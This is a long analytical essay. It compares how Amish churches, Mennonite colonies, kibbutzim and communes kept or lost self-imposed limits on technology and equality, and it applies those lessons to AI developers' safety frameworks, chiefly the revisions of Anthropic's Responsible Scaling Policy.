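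From the late 1990s, many kibbutzim began to pay members different salaries for different jobs. By 2011, 75 per cent of the 277 kibbutzim called themselves "renewed", a legal category that allows unequal pay and private ownership. Fewer than a quarter remained "cooperative", and Carmon and Palgi note that most of these were fairly prosperous or religious. Renewed kibbutzim still tax members' incomes to support those who earn little, so they kept part of the original purpose.

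The debts and the second and third generations arrived at about the same time, but the debts did not hit every kibbutz equally. *Economic Crisis and Disillusionment from Socialism* (Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues, 2025) uses this variation, comparing the government's mid-1990s ratings of how badly each kibbutz had suffered with election results from 1977 to 2019 and with surveys of members that began in 1989.

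Before the crisis, the hard-hit kibbutzim had voted much like the rest and had not given up their children's houses any earlier, so their socialism had probably not already faded. Afterwards, the vote for right-wing parties in the worst-hit kibbutzim rose by 2.5 to 3 percentage points relative to the least affected, roughly doubling. Support for unequal pay was also almost half a standard deviation higher there. Turnover alone cannot explain these gaps, because kibbutzim with large and small debts had heirs of much the same age.

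In the first years, the debt crisis shifted opinion towards market wages among adults of every age. The effect later disappeared among people who had been over 45 at the time. It lasted mainly among those who had been between 15 and 29, and to a lesser extent among those who had been in their thirties and early forties. Agreements to write off part of the debt restored members' trust in their leaders but not their support for equal pay. As older members died, those whose views the crisis had permanently changed made up more of the assembly, where a reform needed an overwhelming majority.

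Because this method measures only differences between kibbutzim, it cannot detect a slow decline that affected all of them. Such a decline seems to have happened, since the children's houses were closing before the debts came due.

### How much turnover explains

People inside the kibbutz movement often blame the young. Darom, a kibbutz member, wrote that the third and fourth generations had steered the kibbutzim in a different direction, but that how and why still needed research. Tamara Gal-Sarai, one of the younger members, complained in Time's *The End of a Zionist Idyll* that the Israeli press "blames us for killing their utopia".

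A single survey cannot show whether generational turnover wears down a limit. If members aged 30 want private salaries and members aged 70 do not, the reason may be that they belong to different generations, or that people of 30 have children to raise and most of their earning years ahead. Following them over time does not fully solve this, because age is always the current year minus the year of birth, so any two of these determine the third. Comparing kibbutzim founded at different times offers a way around the problem. In 1985 a kibbutz from the 1910s had grandchildren of founders among its members, while one from 1948 was still run largely by its founders. If turnover wears down a limit by itself, the older kibbutz should have given up equal sharing sooner than a younger one with the same debts and politics.

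A comparison of kibbutzim would need to match them on politics, because what members were taught apparently made a difference. The kibbutzim belonged to rival movements, and Abramitzky found that those in the more socialist one, the Artzi, were almost 20 percentage points more likely to have kept equal sharing in 2004, even though their members were also inheriting the system.

Turnover alone is not enough to end a limit. Everyone who took part in the first Amish decisions against the car is dead, and their great-grandchildren still don't own one. A limit can also fail among the people who chose it, as the founders with their kettles showed. The best evidence for turnover as a cause supports a narrower claim, that it can make a temporary shock permanent by replacing members who would have returned to the old view with members who formed their opinions during the crisis. Turnover then also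 makes the limit harder to restore. A child born in 2000 on a kibbutz that had just introduced separate salaries is now 26, and she has heard about equal pay from her grandparents but has never lived under it.

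## Why some limits last: splits, selection and the form of the rule

Limits have failed among the people who chose them as well as among their heirs, but the Old Order Amish have kept their bans on car ownership, television and grid power for generations while growing in number. Elizabethtown College put their population at 421,200 in June 2026, 32 per cent above its 2017 estimate, and the population doubles about every 20 years. Couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of the children join the church. Very few outsiders join.

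Large families explain why there are so many Amish people, but the Amish still drive buggies partly because the count leaves out churches whose members drive cars. Amish America's *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* (2026) reports that several new factions have recently formed among Lancaster County's Amish, who had generally kept together, and that some are much more progressive than others. If one of these factions adopts cars, the settlement's total of 45,575 will shrink without anyone moving away.

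The Old Order came out of such a division. Amish ministers met repeatedly between 1862 and 1878 but failed to reconcile conservative and progressive congregations. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Amish Timeline*, the conservatives withdrew, pledging to keep the old order, while most of the progressive congregations formed conferences that eventually merged with the Mennonite Church. The last Amish congregation in Europe joined the Mennonites in 1937. Many descendants of the Amish of 1862 probably own cars. The limits have such a long record partly because the people who kept them when churches divided also kept the name Old Order.

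### Who leaves when a church divides

Many of the later divisions began with a dispute over shunning. If a baptised member left for a more permissive church, some Amish held that he had broken his vow and that his old church must go on shunning him. Others would stop once another plain church had accepted him. The choice of rule affected whether a member who left in order to own a car would continue to be shunned. Under the milder rule, he could join a church that allowed cars and still eat at his parents' table.

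The World Religions and Spirituality Project and Petrovich (2017), in *More Than Forty Amish Affiliations?*, trace the main divisions of the twentieth century.

| Date | New group | Its position in the dispute | Its technology afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | Peachey church, Pennsylvania | Against strict shunning | Electricity, and later cars |
| 1913–17 | Swartzentruber Amish, Ohio | For strict shunning | No motors in the fields |
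| 1927 | Beachy Amish, Pennsylvania | Against strict shunning | Cars and electricity within a year |
| 1955 | Andy Weaver Amish, Ohio | For strict shunning | Generators, milking machines and mobile phones only rarely |
| 1960s | New Order Amish, Ohio and elsewhere | For teaching that believers can be sure of salvation | No cars, but some churches allow field tractors and grid power |

The Beachy Amish took up cars so quickly that many of them must have wanted one beforehand. In Amish America's *Q&A with Professor Karen Johnson-Weiner*, Johnson-Weiner traced the Swartzentruber quarrel to shunning. Petrovich thinks Bishop Sam Yoder and his followers also wanted to hold back technological change. The majority made some concessions on dress to keep the conservatives, according to Amish America's *Swartzentruber Amish*, but the groups parted in 1917. Some neighbours and relatives could no longer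 worship together or marry one another afterwards.

A split can protect a limit or end it, depending on who leaves. Suppose 40 of a church's 100 members want cars. If 25 of those 40 leave, only 15 of the remaining 75, or 20 per cent, still want them. If 25 opponents leave instead, the 40 who want cars become a majority.

Something like the second case happened in northern Mexico. A long mid-twentieth-century drought sent many Mennonites from Chihuahua to work on Canadian farms. They brought back modern goods, and evangelical missionaries came with them. According to Nobbs-Thiessen's *Military Bases and Rubber Tires*, this led to a bitter conflict over rubber tyres that drove conservative families to Bolivia in 1967 and 1968. Stricter families from Durango left in a similar way to found the desert colony of Sabinal.

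Anabaptistwiki's *Altkolonier Mennonitengemeinde, Mexico* cites membership figures from an encyclopedia that Donald Kraybill published in 2010. Old Colony churches in Mexico that accepted cars, rubber tyres and electricity had 16,525 members in 18 colonies, while those that still used horses had 3,200 members in 12. The stricter churches averaged fewer than 270 members per colony, compared with more than 900 for the others.

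These figures make the limit look weaker than it was, because they leave out the strict families who had gone to Bolivia and Belize. They also don't establish that the departures caused the change. People who emigrate over rubber tyres have usually decided they are losing the argument, so the colonies they left might have accepted cars anyway.

Dividing also takes land. An Old Colony settlement traditionally buys land for its daughter colony, and in Mexico many settlements had to do so before they were properly established themselves. The Amish have divided more easily. Elizabethtown College recorded 43 new Amish settlements in the past year and lists the wish to resolve church conflicts among the reasons for founding them. A dissatisfied family in Ohio can move to a stricter or milder church and still be Amish.

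Some divisions have little to do with limits. The Swartzentruber Amish have since broken into at least six factions that do not share communion, though their rules are so alike that members often cannot tell which faction a stranger belongs to. Petrovich attributes most of these breaks to personality clashes and misunderstandings.

### Do strict churches keep more of their children?

After the churches divide, they grow at different rates. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* (Hickey, 2011) cites figures for Ohio in 2005 from a study by Charles Hurst and David McConnell. The Andy Weaver Amish retained 97 per cent of their children, the less conservative Old Order 86 per cent, and the New Order 60 per cent.

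Differences of this size compound over generations. If every couple has six children, each generation is three times as large as the last before anyone leaves. A stricter group that retains 97 per cent then grows by a factor of 2.91 per generation, and a group that retains 60 per cent grows by a factor of 1.8. After two generations they are 8.47 and 3.24 times their original sizes, so if they started equal, the stricter group has about 72 per cent of the total.

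| Retention in the stricter and milder group | Children per couple | Stricter group's share after one generation | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% and 60% | 6 in both | 62% | 72% | 81% |
| 97% and 86% | 6 in both | 53% | 56% | 59% |
| 97% and 60% | 7 and 6 | 65% | 78% | 87% |

The first row compares the extremes. In the Holmes County area, Petrovich counted 157 mainstream Old Order districts, 31 Andy Weaver districts and only 27 New Order districts of all kinds, so the second row is closer to the comparison that matters there. The stricter group gains much more slowly in that row. If one in 18 of its members moved to the milder group in each generation, perhaps because a whole district relaxed its rules, that would cancel the gain and the two groups would stay the same size.

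Differences in family size could speed the process up. *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025) compared national survey data with 71 Amish directories and found just over six children per woman in both. The survey data implied 8.4 children each for married women who spoke Pennsylvania Dutch, the usual Amish language, and 11.2 for those who also lived on farms without a telephone, a group that probably includes many of the strictest Amish. The 11.2 estimate comes from a small sample, and the directories cannot confirm it because many of the strictest churches do not produce any.

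The arithmetic does not explain why retention rates differ. Families choose their churches, and those with restless children may choose a milder one. For example, a strict church might have 100 families of equal size, of which 80 keep 95 per cent of their children and 20 keep only half, giving an overall rate of 86 per cent. A milder church of 100 families might keep 70 per cent. If the 20 families move to the milder church, the strict church's rate rises to 95 per cent and the milder one's falls to 67. The gap grows from 16 points to 28, although no child has made a different decision. Real departures do cluster by family, and in Geauga 22 families accounted for more than a third of them.

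The New Order figure is a particularly poor guide to the effect of technology. According to Petrovich, the main New Order group in Holmes County, which accounts for 18 of the 27 New Order districts there, allows neither field tractors nor public electricity. That makes it about as restrictive as many Old Order districts nearby. The New Order churches differ mostly in religion. They teach that a believer can be sure of salvation, organise supervised youth activities, and rarely discipline someone for joining another Anabaptist church. A young person who has learned that faith is a personal matter, and who can become a Mennonite without losing his family, has less reason to stay Amish, whatever technology his church allows.

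In the stricter groups, several influences on retention occur together. Hickey reports that young people in these groups are taught that leaving will lead them straight to hell, and argues that they are less prepared for life outside. Isolation would raise retention even if the technology rules had no effect of their own. But the rules also help create that isolation, so holding it constant in a study would remove part of the rules' effect on retention.

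Departure rates over time do not simply follow strictness either. In Geauga, the share of people leaving fell from almost a third to one in twenty while the churches were accepting factory work. Hickey tentatively suggests that the outside world moved away from the Amish faster than they moved towards it, as jobs came to demand more education and American habits came to seem more threatening to Amish parents. He also points out that nobody can measure the effect of leaving school after eighth grade, because there is no comparable group of Amish people who went to high school.

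Lancaster County can help separate two of the influences on whether young people stay, shunning and technology rules, because its churches practise strict shunning but allow much technology. If shunning matters more, Lancaster's retention should resemble that of the Andy Weaver churches. If the technology rules matter more, it should be closer to that of Old Order districts in Ohio with similar equipment.

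### Strictness among communes

Communes make a better test in one respect, because there are many of them and most have failed. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) collected records of the taboos and ritual requirements in 83 nineteenth-century American communes to test an idea close to Iannaccone's, that people who accept demanding rules show that they mean to cooperate.

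They found that religious communes with more demanding requirements lasted longer, but that secular communes showed no such connection. The burden of a rule is therefore not enough to hold a group together. One explanation, which the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge gave for religious communes in general, is that members expect their main reward after death. Members of a secular commune expect to live better now, and if they don't, they have little reason to put up with the rules. Religious leaders can also appeal to doctrine when members disagree.

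The finding is a correlation, and the causation could run partly the other way. A commune that survives for 50 years has more time to adopt rules than one that closes after two, and it leaves more documents for historians to find them in. Religious communes may also have differed from secular ones in money, skills or the kind of people they attracted.

*Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) shows how much such differences can matter. It followed 454 North American communes from 1995 to 2000, during which 85 disbanded. Of the religious communes, 86 per cent survived, compared with 78 per cent of the others. But the religious communes were also older on average, and older communes tended to survive. Once the analysis accounted for age, size, land ownership and several other characteristics, the effect of religion was no longer statistically significant. Larger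 communes and those that owned their land were more likely to survive. Joining fees, shared income and a rural location, which the study used as rough measures of strictness, made no significant difference.

This result weakens the case for religion and strictness without disproving it. The full analysis had complete data for only 233 communes, too few to detect a moderate effect reliably, and its best estimate was still that religion raised the odds of survival by almost half. Bader and colleagues also left out 96 communes they could not trace, many of which had probably closed. The directories they used did not cover Hutterite colonies or traditional monasteries. Five years is also a short time to observe a community.

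Both studies measured how long communes lasted, but a commune can survive after giving up its limits. The kibbutzim still exist, though members now have their own kettles and kitchens, and most kibbutzim pay members unequally. Most of those that kept equal sharing were prosperous or religious, which fits both studies' findings and so gives no reason to prefer either.

### What the rules themselves have in common

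No study has compared technology limits across communities to see which kinds of rule last. The cases in the earlier sections allow a rough comparison.

| Limit | Can neighbours see a breach? | Permitted substitute | Who bears most of the cost | Cost of leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amish ban on owning cars | Yes | Buggy, hired van | All households | High | Held for about a century |
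| Steel wheels at Shipyard | Yes | Steel-wheeled tractor | All farmers | High | Held for over 50 years |
| Amish bans on cell phones | Rarely | Shared or black-box phone | Business owners | High | Many members break them |
| Guild bans on the ribbon loom | Sometimes | Hand loom | Masters with capital | Low for rich merchants | Broken in London, overruled in Basel |
| Kibbutz objections to kettles | Sometimes | Communal dining hall | All members | Lower for skilled members | Gave way |
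| Old Colony ban on cars in Mexico | Yes | Horse and buggy | All households | Falling | Gave way in most churches |
| Quaker plain dress | Yes | None needed | All members | Low | Gave way |

Anyone who fills in such a table knows how each case ended, and that knowledge can influence the entries. Seven cases are also too few to separate the effects of this many features. Even so, some comparisons within the table are more informative than others.

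The Amish rules on cars and cell phones come closest to a fair comparison, because the same churches made both. Members face the same shunning and attend the same council meetings, but a phone fits in a pocket and is easier to hide than a car in the yard. Television falls between the two, since it sits inside the house. Amish families take turns hosting the church service, about once a year each. Relatives and neighbours often help them scrub the walls and clean out the cupboards beforehand, and on the Saturday evening they move the furniture aside for the benches. A television, unlike a phone, would be hard to hide from so many helpers. Even so, Petrovich notes that the most progressive Old Order districts now overlook family DVD players.

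Visibility seems to help a rule last only when the community can still act on the breaches it sees. Everyone could see whether a Quaker wore plain dress, and everyone on a Mexican colony could see a truck, but in both communities the penalty for a visible breach had lost much of its force. Anabaptistwiki reports that Old Colony members in Mexico take excommunication less and less seriously, and by 1996 some 35,000 Mexican Mennonites had moved back to Canada, where an excommunicated family could make a living. The link between visibility and enforcement is an inference from a few cases, but the mechanism is clear, because members have less reason to obey a rule when the penalty is weak.

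A clear rule helps neighbours judge what they see. A deacon can tell whether a wheel is steel or rubber without asking what the farmer intended. The Kenton Amish, a strict group, refuse fellowship with any church that allows pressurised lanterns or rides to work by car, so a district considering either one knows what it stands to lose. The rule that a telephone must stand away from the house was less clear, and it allowed telephones to move from the lane to the shop. However, the guilds and the kibbutzim also lost rules that were clear.

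Substitutes for the banned technology were available both where limits held and where they failed. A hired van lets an Amish family attend a distant funeral without owning a car, and the ban on ownership would surely be harder to keep without it. The black-box phone did not stop members from buying cell phones. The van meets most of the need for a car, whereas the phone in its plywood case is designed without the privacy that many users want. Whether a substitute relieves pressure on a limit probably depends on how well people can do without the benefits it leaves out.

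The idea that a limit lasts longer when its burden is shared evenly has better support, at least in theory. The few masters who grew rich from ribbon looms had both the motive and the money to get around the rule. A ban on cars, by contrast, affects every household, although it affects a contractor more than a farmer. But equality alone may not be enough, because every kibbutz couple gave up the kettle and wanted it back.

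Regular review is the factor that least distinguishes the communities whose limits lasted from those whose limits did not. Amish churches reconsider their rules twice a year, but guild assemblies also read out their regulations, and kibbutz members could raise anything at their weekly assembly. What happens when members disagree may matter more. An Amish church that cannot agree may have to postpone communion, which puts pressure on everyone to settle the dispute, and the old rule stands in the meantime. Nobody has tested whether this makes a limit last longer.

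Researchers could test some of these ideas with existing records. The directories that Stone and colleagues assembled cover 54,731 Amish households. In the directories that list telephones, about 52 per cent of people had none listed. A researcher could note what each church's rules said about telephones in one edition, then check later editions to see where listings had spread. This would record the features of each rule before anyone knew the outcome, but it would miss phones that their owners didn't disclose.

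### What it costs to leave

Hickey, who compares the Amish with the Quakers, thinks much of the difference in their fortunes came from how they treated people who broke the rules. Quakers disowned members for offences such as marrying outsiders, but did not shun them. Many of the disowned kept close ties with their old communities and found that they had lost little and gained a good deal of freedom. Quaker children were also members from birth, so they had no time to experiment before the rules applied to them and never had to promise to keep them. Hickey thinks the Quakers were too strict with the young and too lenient with those they disowned. As members left, some Quaker communities relaxed their discipline, while others refused to and died out.

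He cautions that the Quakers might have changed even with Amish methods. They spoke English and lived much closer to the society around them, and historians have seldom studied exactly why Quakers left in the early nineteenth century. The comparison is plausible, but it rests on two groups that differed in many ways besides shunning.

The effects of shunning on people are better documented. Plasil spent six months at Shipyard, the Old Colony settlement in Belize that has kept its steel wheels, soon after the preachers had banned the men who met to study the Bible. Shops refused to serve the banned families, schools turned away their children, and some people threw stones on their roofs. The preachers also banned several older parents who would not stop seeing their excommunicated sons and daughters.

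No one told Sarah, whose husband was one of the first to be expelled, when her mother died. Her brothers and sisters drove past her house on the way to the funeral. Tina and her husband took their first baby to meet his parents, who hid at the back of the house and pretended to be out. Her brother-in-law told his children that Mexicans lived in their uncle's home.

Members who stayed in the old church told Plasil that they suffered from the conflict as well, and the preachers did not take the decision lightly. They had expected the dissenters to repent or move to a more modern colony, as people under the ban usually did. Peter, who had delivered two thousand babies in 26 years working for the colony, said the preachers offered not to excommunicate him if he moved away. He refused because Shipyard was his home. The banned families opened their own school and helped one another slaughter cattle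 and bury their dead. The preachers had little left to threaten the families with because they had already used their heaviest penalty.

This severity may also have done little to protect the limits on technology directly, because the colony could forgive the use of a forbidden machine more easily than a challenge to the preachers' authority. Sarah recalled a service at which the preacher withheld communion from people who studied the Bible together, but offered it to members who had gone to a neighbouring village to drink and watch television, provided they were willing to change.

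The retention figures for strict churches include both young people who stay out of conviction and those who stay because they could not bear to lose their parents. A church directory does not distinguish between them. To tell them apart, someone would have to interview young people privately before baptism, then ask them years later whether they would still make the same promise.

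## What has happened to AI developers' own limits

AI developers publish their limits as dated documents, whereas an Amish bishop goes through the Ordnung from memory. Anyone can therefore compare what a company promised one year with what it promised the next. Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, published the first of these limits only in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar.

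These safety frameworks consist mainly of if-then rules. If tests show that a model has a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, the developer must have certain safeguards in place. Some prevent misuse, like a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents. Others keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it.

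A pause commitment is a developer's promise that, if its safeguards are not ready, it will stop training or releasing models until they are. Without this commitment, the developer has a list of precautions but has not promised to forgo anything.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's first, acknowledges that it follows the spirit of an idea that the researcher Paul Christiano and the testing group ARC Evals were developing. It sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, with level 2 for the models of the day and level 3, or ASL-3, for more dangerous ones. The company left level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later. The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), described the first as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's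 safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the same sentence.

Anthropic's commitments always had an exception. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its own safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It said that it would then press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund, who quote both clauses, point out that this made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

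The 2024 version also relaxed some rules that Anthropic had failed to keep. In a review of its first year under the policy, the company reported a few lapses, all of which it thought posed minimal risk. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and the new policy extended the deadline from three months to six. In one area, its tests were not designed to show that a model had the required safety margin, which had to cover a sixfold increase in scale. The new policy replaced that fixed margin with rough estimates. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that the short deadline had led to rushed tests and that nobody yet knew how to measure such a margin. Still, it was changing its rules to match what it already did, much as Hutterite preachers did when a ban had failed.

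Two smaller changes followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. In May, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic explained that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people misusing an unguarded model, and that few employees would be capable of theft. That may well be right, but the company narrowed the standard just when it had to meet it.

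Changing the policy is much easier than changing an Amish Ordnung. The chief executive and the staff member responsible for the policy propose a revision, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. Employees do not vote, and they have no equivalent of the Amish practice of postponing communion when members disagree about the Ordnung.

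### Version 3.0 drops the pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause and moved the most demanding safeguards into the industry recommendations, which it said it could not commit to following alone.

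Anthropic replaced it with two narrower promises to delay. Both concern a "highly capable" model, one that could dramatically speed up AI research. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

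The most likely situation falls between these two, with several companies close together and at least one careless. The table shows how the policy has treated this situation.

| Version | A careless competitor is about to reach the same capability | Anthropic has a clear lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Pause if safeguards are not ready, except in an extreme emergency | Pause if safeguards are not ready |
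| 2024 and 2025 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards and carry on | Pause if safeguards are not ready |
| 2026 | No promise to delay | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |

The second and third rows differ less than the first and second do. Since 2026, though, Anthropic has started from weaker safeguards and needed a reason to raise them, whereas in 2024 it started from strict ones and needed a reason to lower them.

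The rewrite left much of Anthropic's policy in place. The company promised to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did, and Williams and Freund found that it had not lowered any safeguard already in use. It also kept an anonymous channel for staff to report violations and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its procedures. But security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation to the industry.

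The main additions concern disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must assess the overall danger from its models, including some that only its own staff use, and explain why the company went ahead with them. If its case for doing so depends heavily on competitors' models being as dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August issue, also covers changes to the policy since the previous report.

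The company must also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals against which it grades itself. The goals are explicitly not hard commitments, but the company has met some of them. By April 2026 it had launched research projects on unusually strong security. It also aimed to develop an in-house method of finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) that worked at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached that goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

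Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Some changes tightened it. The trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Others loosened it. Complete Risk Reports had gone to all staff with ordinary clearance, but after July the company had to give them to only 200 employees, while the rest received a version with minimal cuts. In April the company added a statement that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. It already had that freedom, and the statement doesn't require it to pause.

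### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic mainly argues that developers face a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what all of them do, so if one stops and the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This resembles the worked example on trade pressure, in which each member's restraint is worth less to him as others give theirs up. However, Anthropic conceded in the new policy that "this situation has not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise because it expected to have to, before any competitor had forced it to do so.

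In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with pushing staff to build filters against biological and chemical weapons, and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. The company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models soon passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in. Meanwhile, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

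Some of the higher safeguards may also have been unachievable. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. The company says it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Church leaders who suspect that many members own phones have a similar reason not to count them. By this argument, a milder rule leads to more honest reporting.

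Williams and Freund, giving their own views on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, were rather negative at first but became more favourable. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind; keep it and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt the company to play down the risk it was adding; or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third. They also valued the Risk Reports, because no other leading developer explained in a structured way why it had gone ahead with its models.

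They still had several objections. Without the commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. A company that stopped would have sent governments a signal they could hardly ignore, whereas one that reports that the risk is too high and then justifies the release will not. Other companies might cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without disclosing anything more. If the problem really is one of collective action, they argue, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

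Other critics consider the change a broken promise. Many people had understood the commitment as binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited the dropped commitment. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of computer scientist Judea Pearl and psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signers want faster AI development, so they cannot all have been asking Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause.

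How serious the breach was depends partly on which version of the commitment one starts from. Nearly all of the 2023 headline promise is gone, but a 2024 footnote already allowed Anthropic to carry on if a competitor did. The company still benefited from the stronger reading for more than two years, with employees and the public, and that is a fair ground for complaint.

The gauges from the first section give a clearer result here than for Amish cars. The policy's wording has changed, though the effect on conduct is uncertain because the exception might have released Anthropic from a pause anyway. Before the change, the company had written that the policy's purpose was to keep the risk from its own models acceptable. It may now go ahead with a model it considers dangerous in absolute terms if it explains why and obtains the required approvals. That is erosion when judged by the written purpose.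 Anthropic would call it adaptation, arguing that the policy was always meant to reduce the danger to the world as a whole, but its fullest statement of that wider aim dates from the day it changed the rule.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

The new policy was soon tested. Developers worry about AI that speeds up AI research, because the better AI that results could speed up research further. Until February 2026, Anthropic's next threshold in this area was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Crossing it would have required the company to explain in detail, in writing, how it had dealt with the risk that its models pursue goals of their own.

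On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but that it was becoming harder and more subjective to rule out a crossing with confidence. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one, which a model would cross if it could fit two years of AI progress into one.

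Anthropic revised the definition again in April and July. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) counts the threshold as met if the company's models could replace its entire research staff at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would have without AI's help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods three times as efficient, effective computing power grows ninefold. A year at double the rate would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81.

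On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, in an amendment to the documents for its planned sale of shares. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording through successive filings. In the first, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. In the 10 November amendment, it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

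The evidence was close. In August Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, the independent nonprofit that ARC Evals had become, examined the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. The forecasts behind the November decision are not public.

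Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. The policy calls for ambitious security research and for complete records of the company's important AI development, with AI systems searching those records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic must also test its models' tendencies systematically, keep its own search for jailbreaks ahead of outsiders' efforts, and publish reports on all this for at least one independent reviewer. It had finished or begun some of this work before it declared the threshold met.

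The promises to delay probably do not apply either. They depend on Anthropic having a "highly capable" model, and the day before its October filing the company wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet that threshold. The company also does not appear to believe that it has a safe lead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as a warning that Anthropic's business will lose to rivals unless it achieves self-improving AI.

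These events fit the argument about perverse incentives. Once crossing the threshold could no longer lead to a pause, Anthropic declared it crossed within nine months, based partly on what it expected from future models. Faster progress would explain the declaration just as well. If the argument about incentives is right, the company gave up most of the rule's force in exchange for an earlier warning.

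In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law limiting the speed of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current.

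### OpenAI's clause on rivals and Google's withdrawn pledge

In April 2025, six months after Anthropic widened its exception, OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework. In it, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

As conditions for using the clause, OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The public acknowledgment is the most useful condition, because outsiders could tell whether OpenAI had met it. The others rely on OpenAI's own judgment when a competitor has just released something OpenAI would like to match. OpenAI had not issued a third version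 of the framework by the time of a September 2026 study of such documents, so the clause was still in force then.

If two developers each have such a clause, one careless release by another company can free them both to lower their safeguards, even if that company never signed anything. Each developer can then truthfully say that it did so only because another company had gone first.

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested its work on drone imagery for the Pentagon, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025, Google published new principles without the list. In them, it promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but names no application that it will refuse. In the accompanying post, Demis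 Hassabis and James Manyika wrote of a global competition for AI leadership and argued that "democracies should lead in AI development".

The old list was a proper limit because a reader could check a weapons contract against it. Under the new wording, Google judges each contract itself. In December 2025 the US Department of Defense chose Google's Gemini as the first model on GenAI.mil, an AI service for its staff. This might not have broken the old pledge, which ruled out weapons but not other military work. But Google gained a large military customer within a year of removing the rule that customer was most likely to test.

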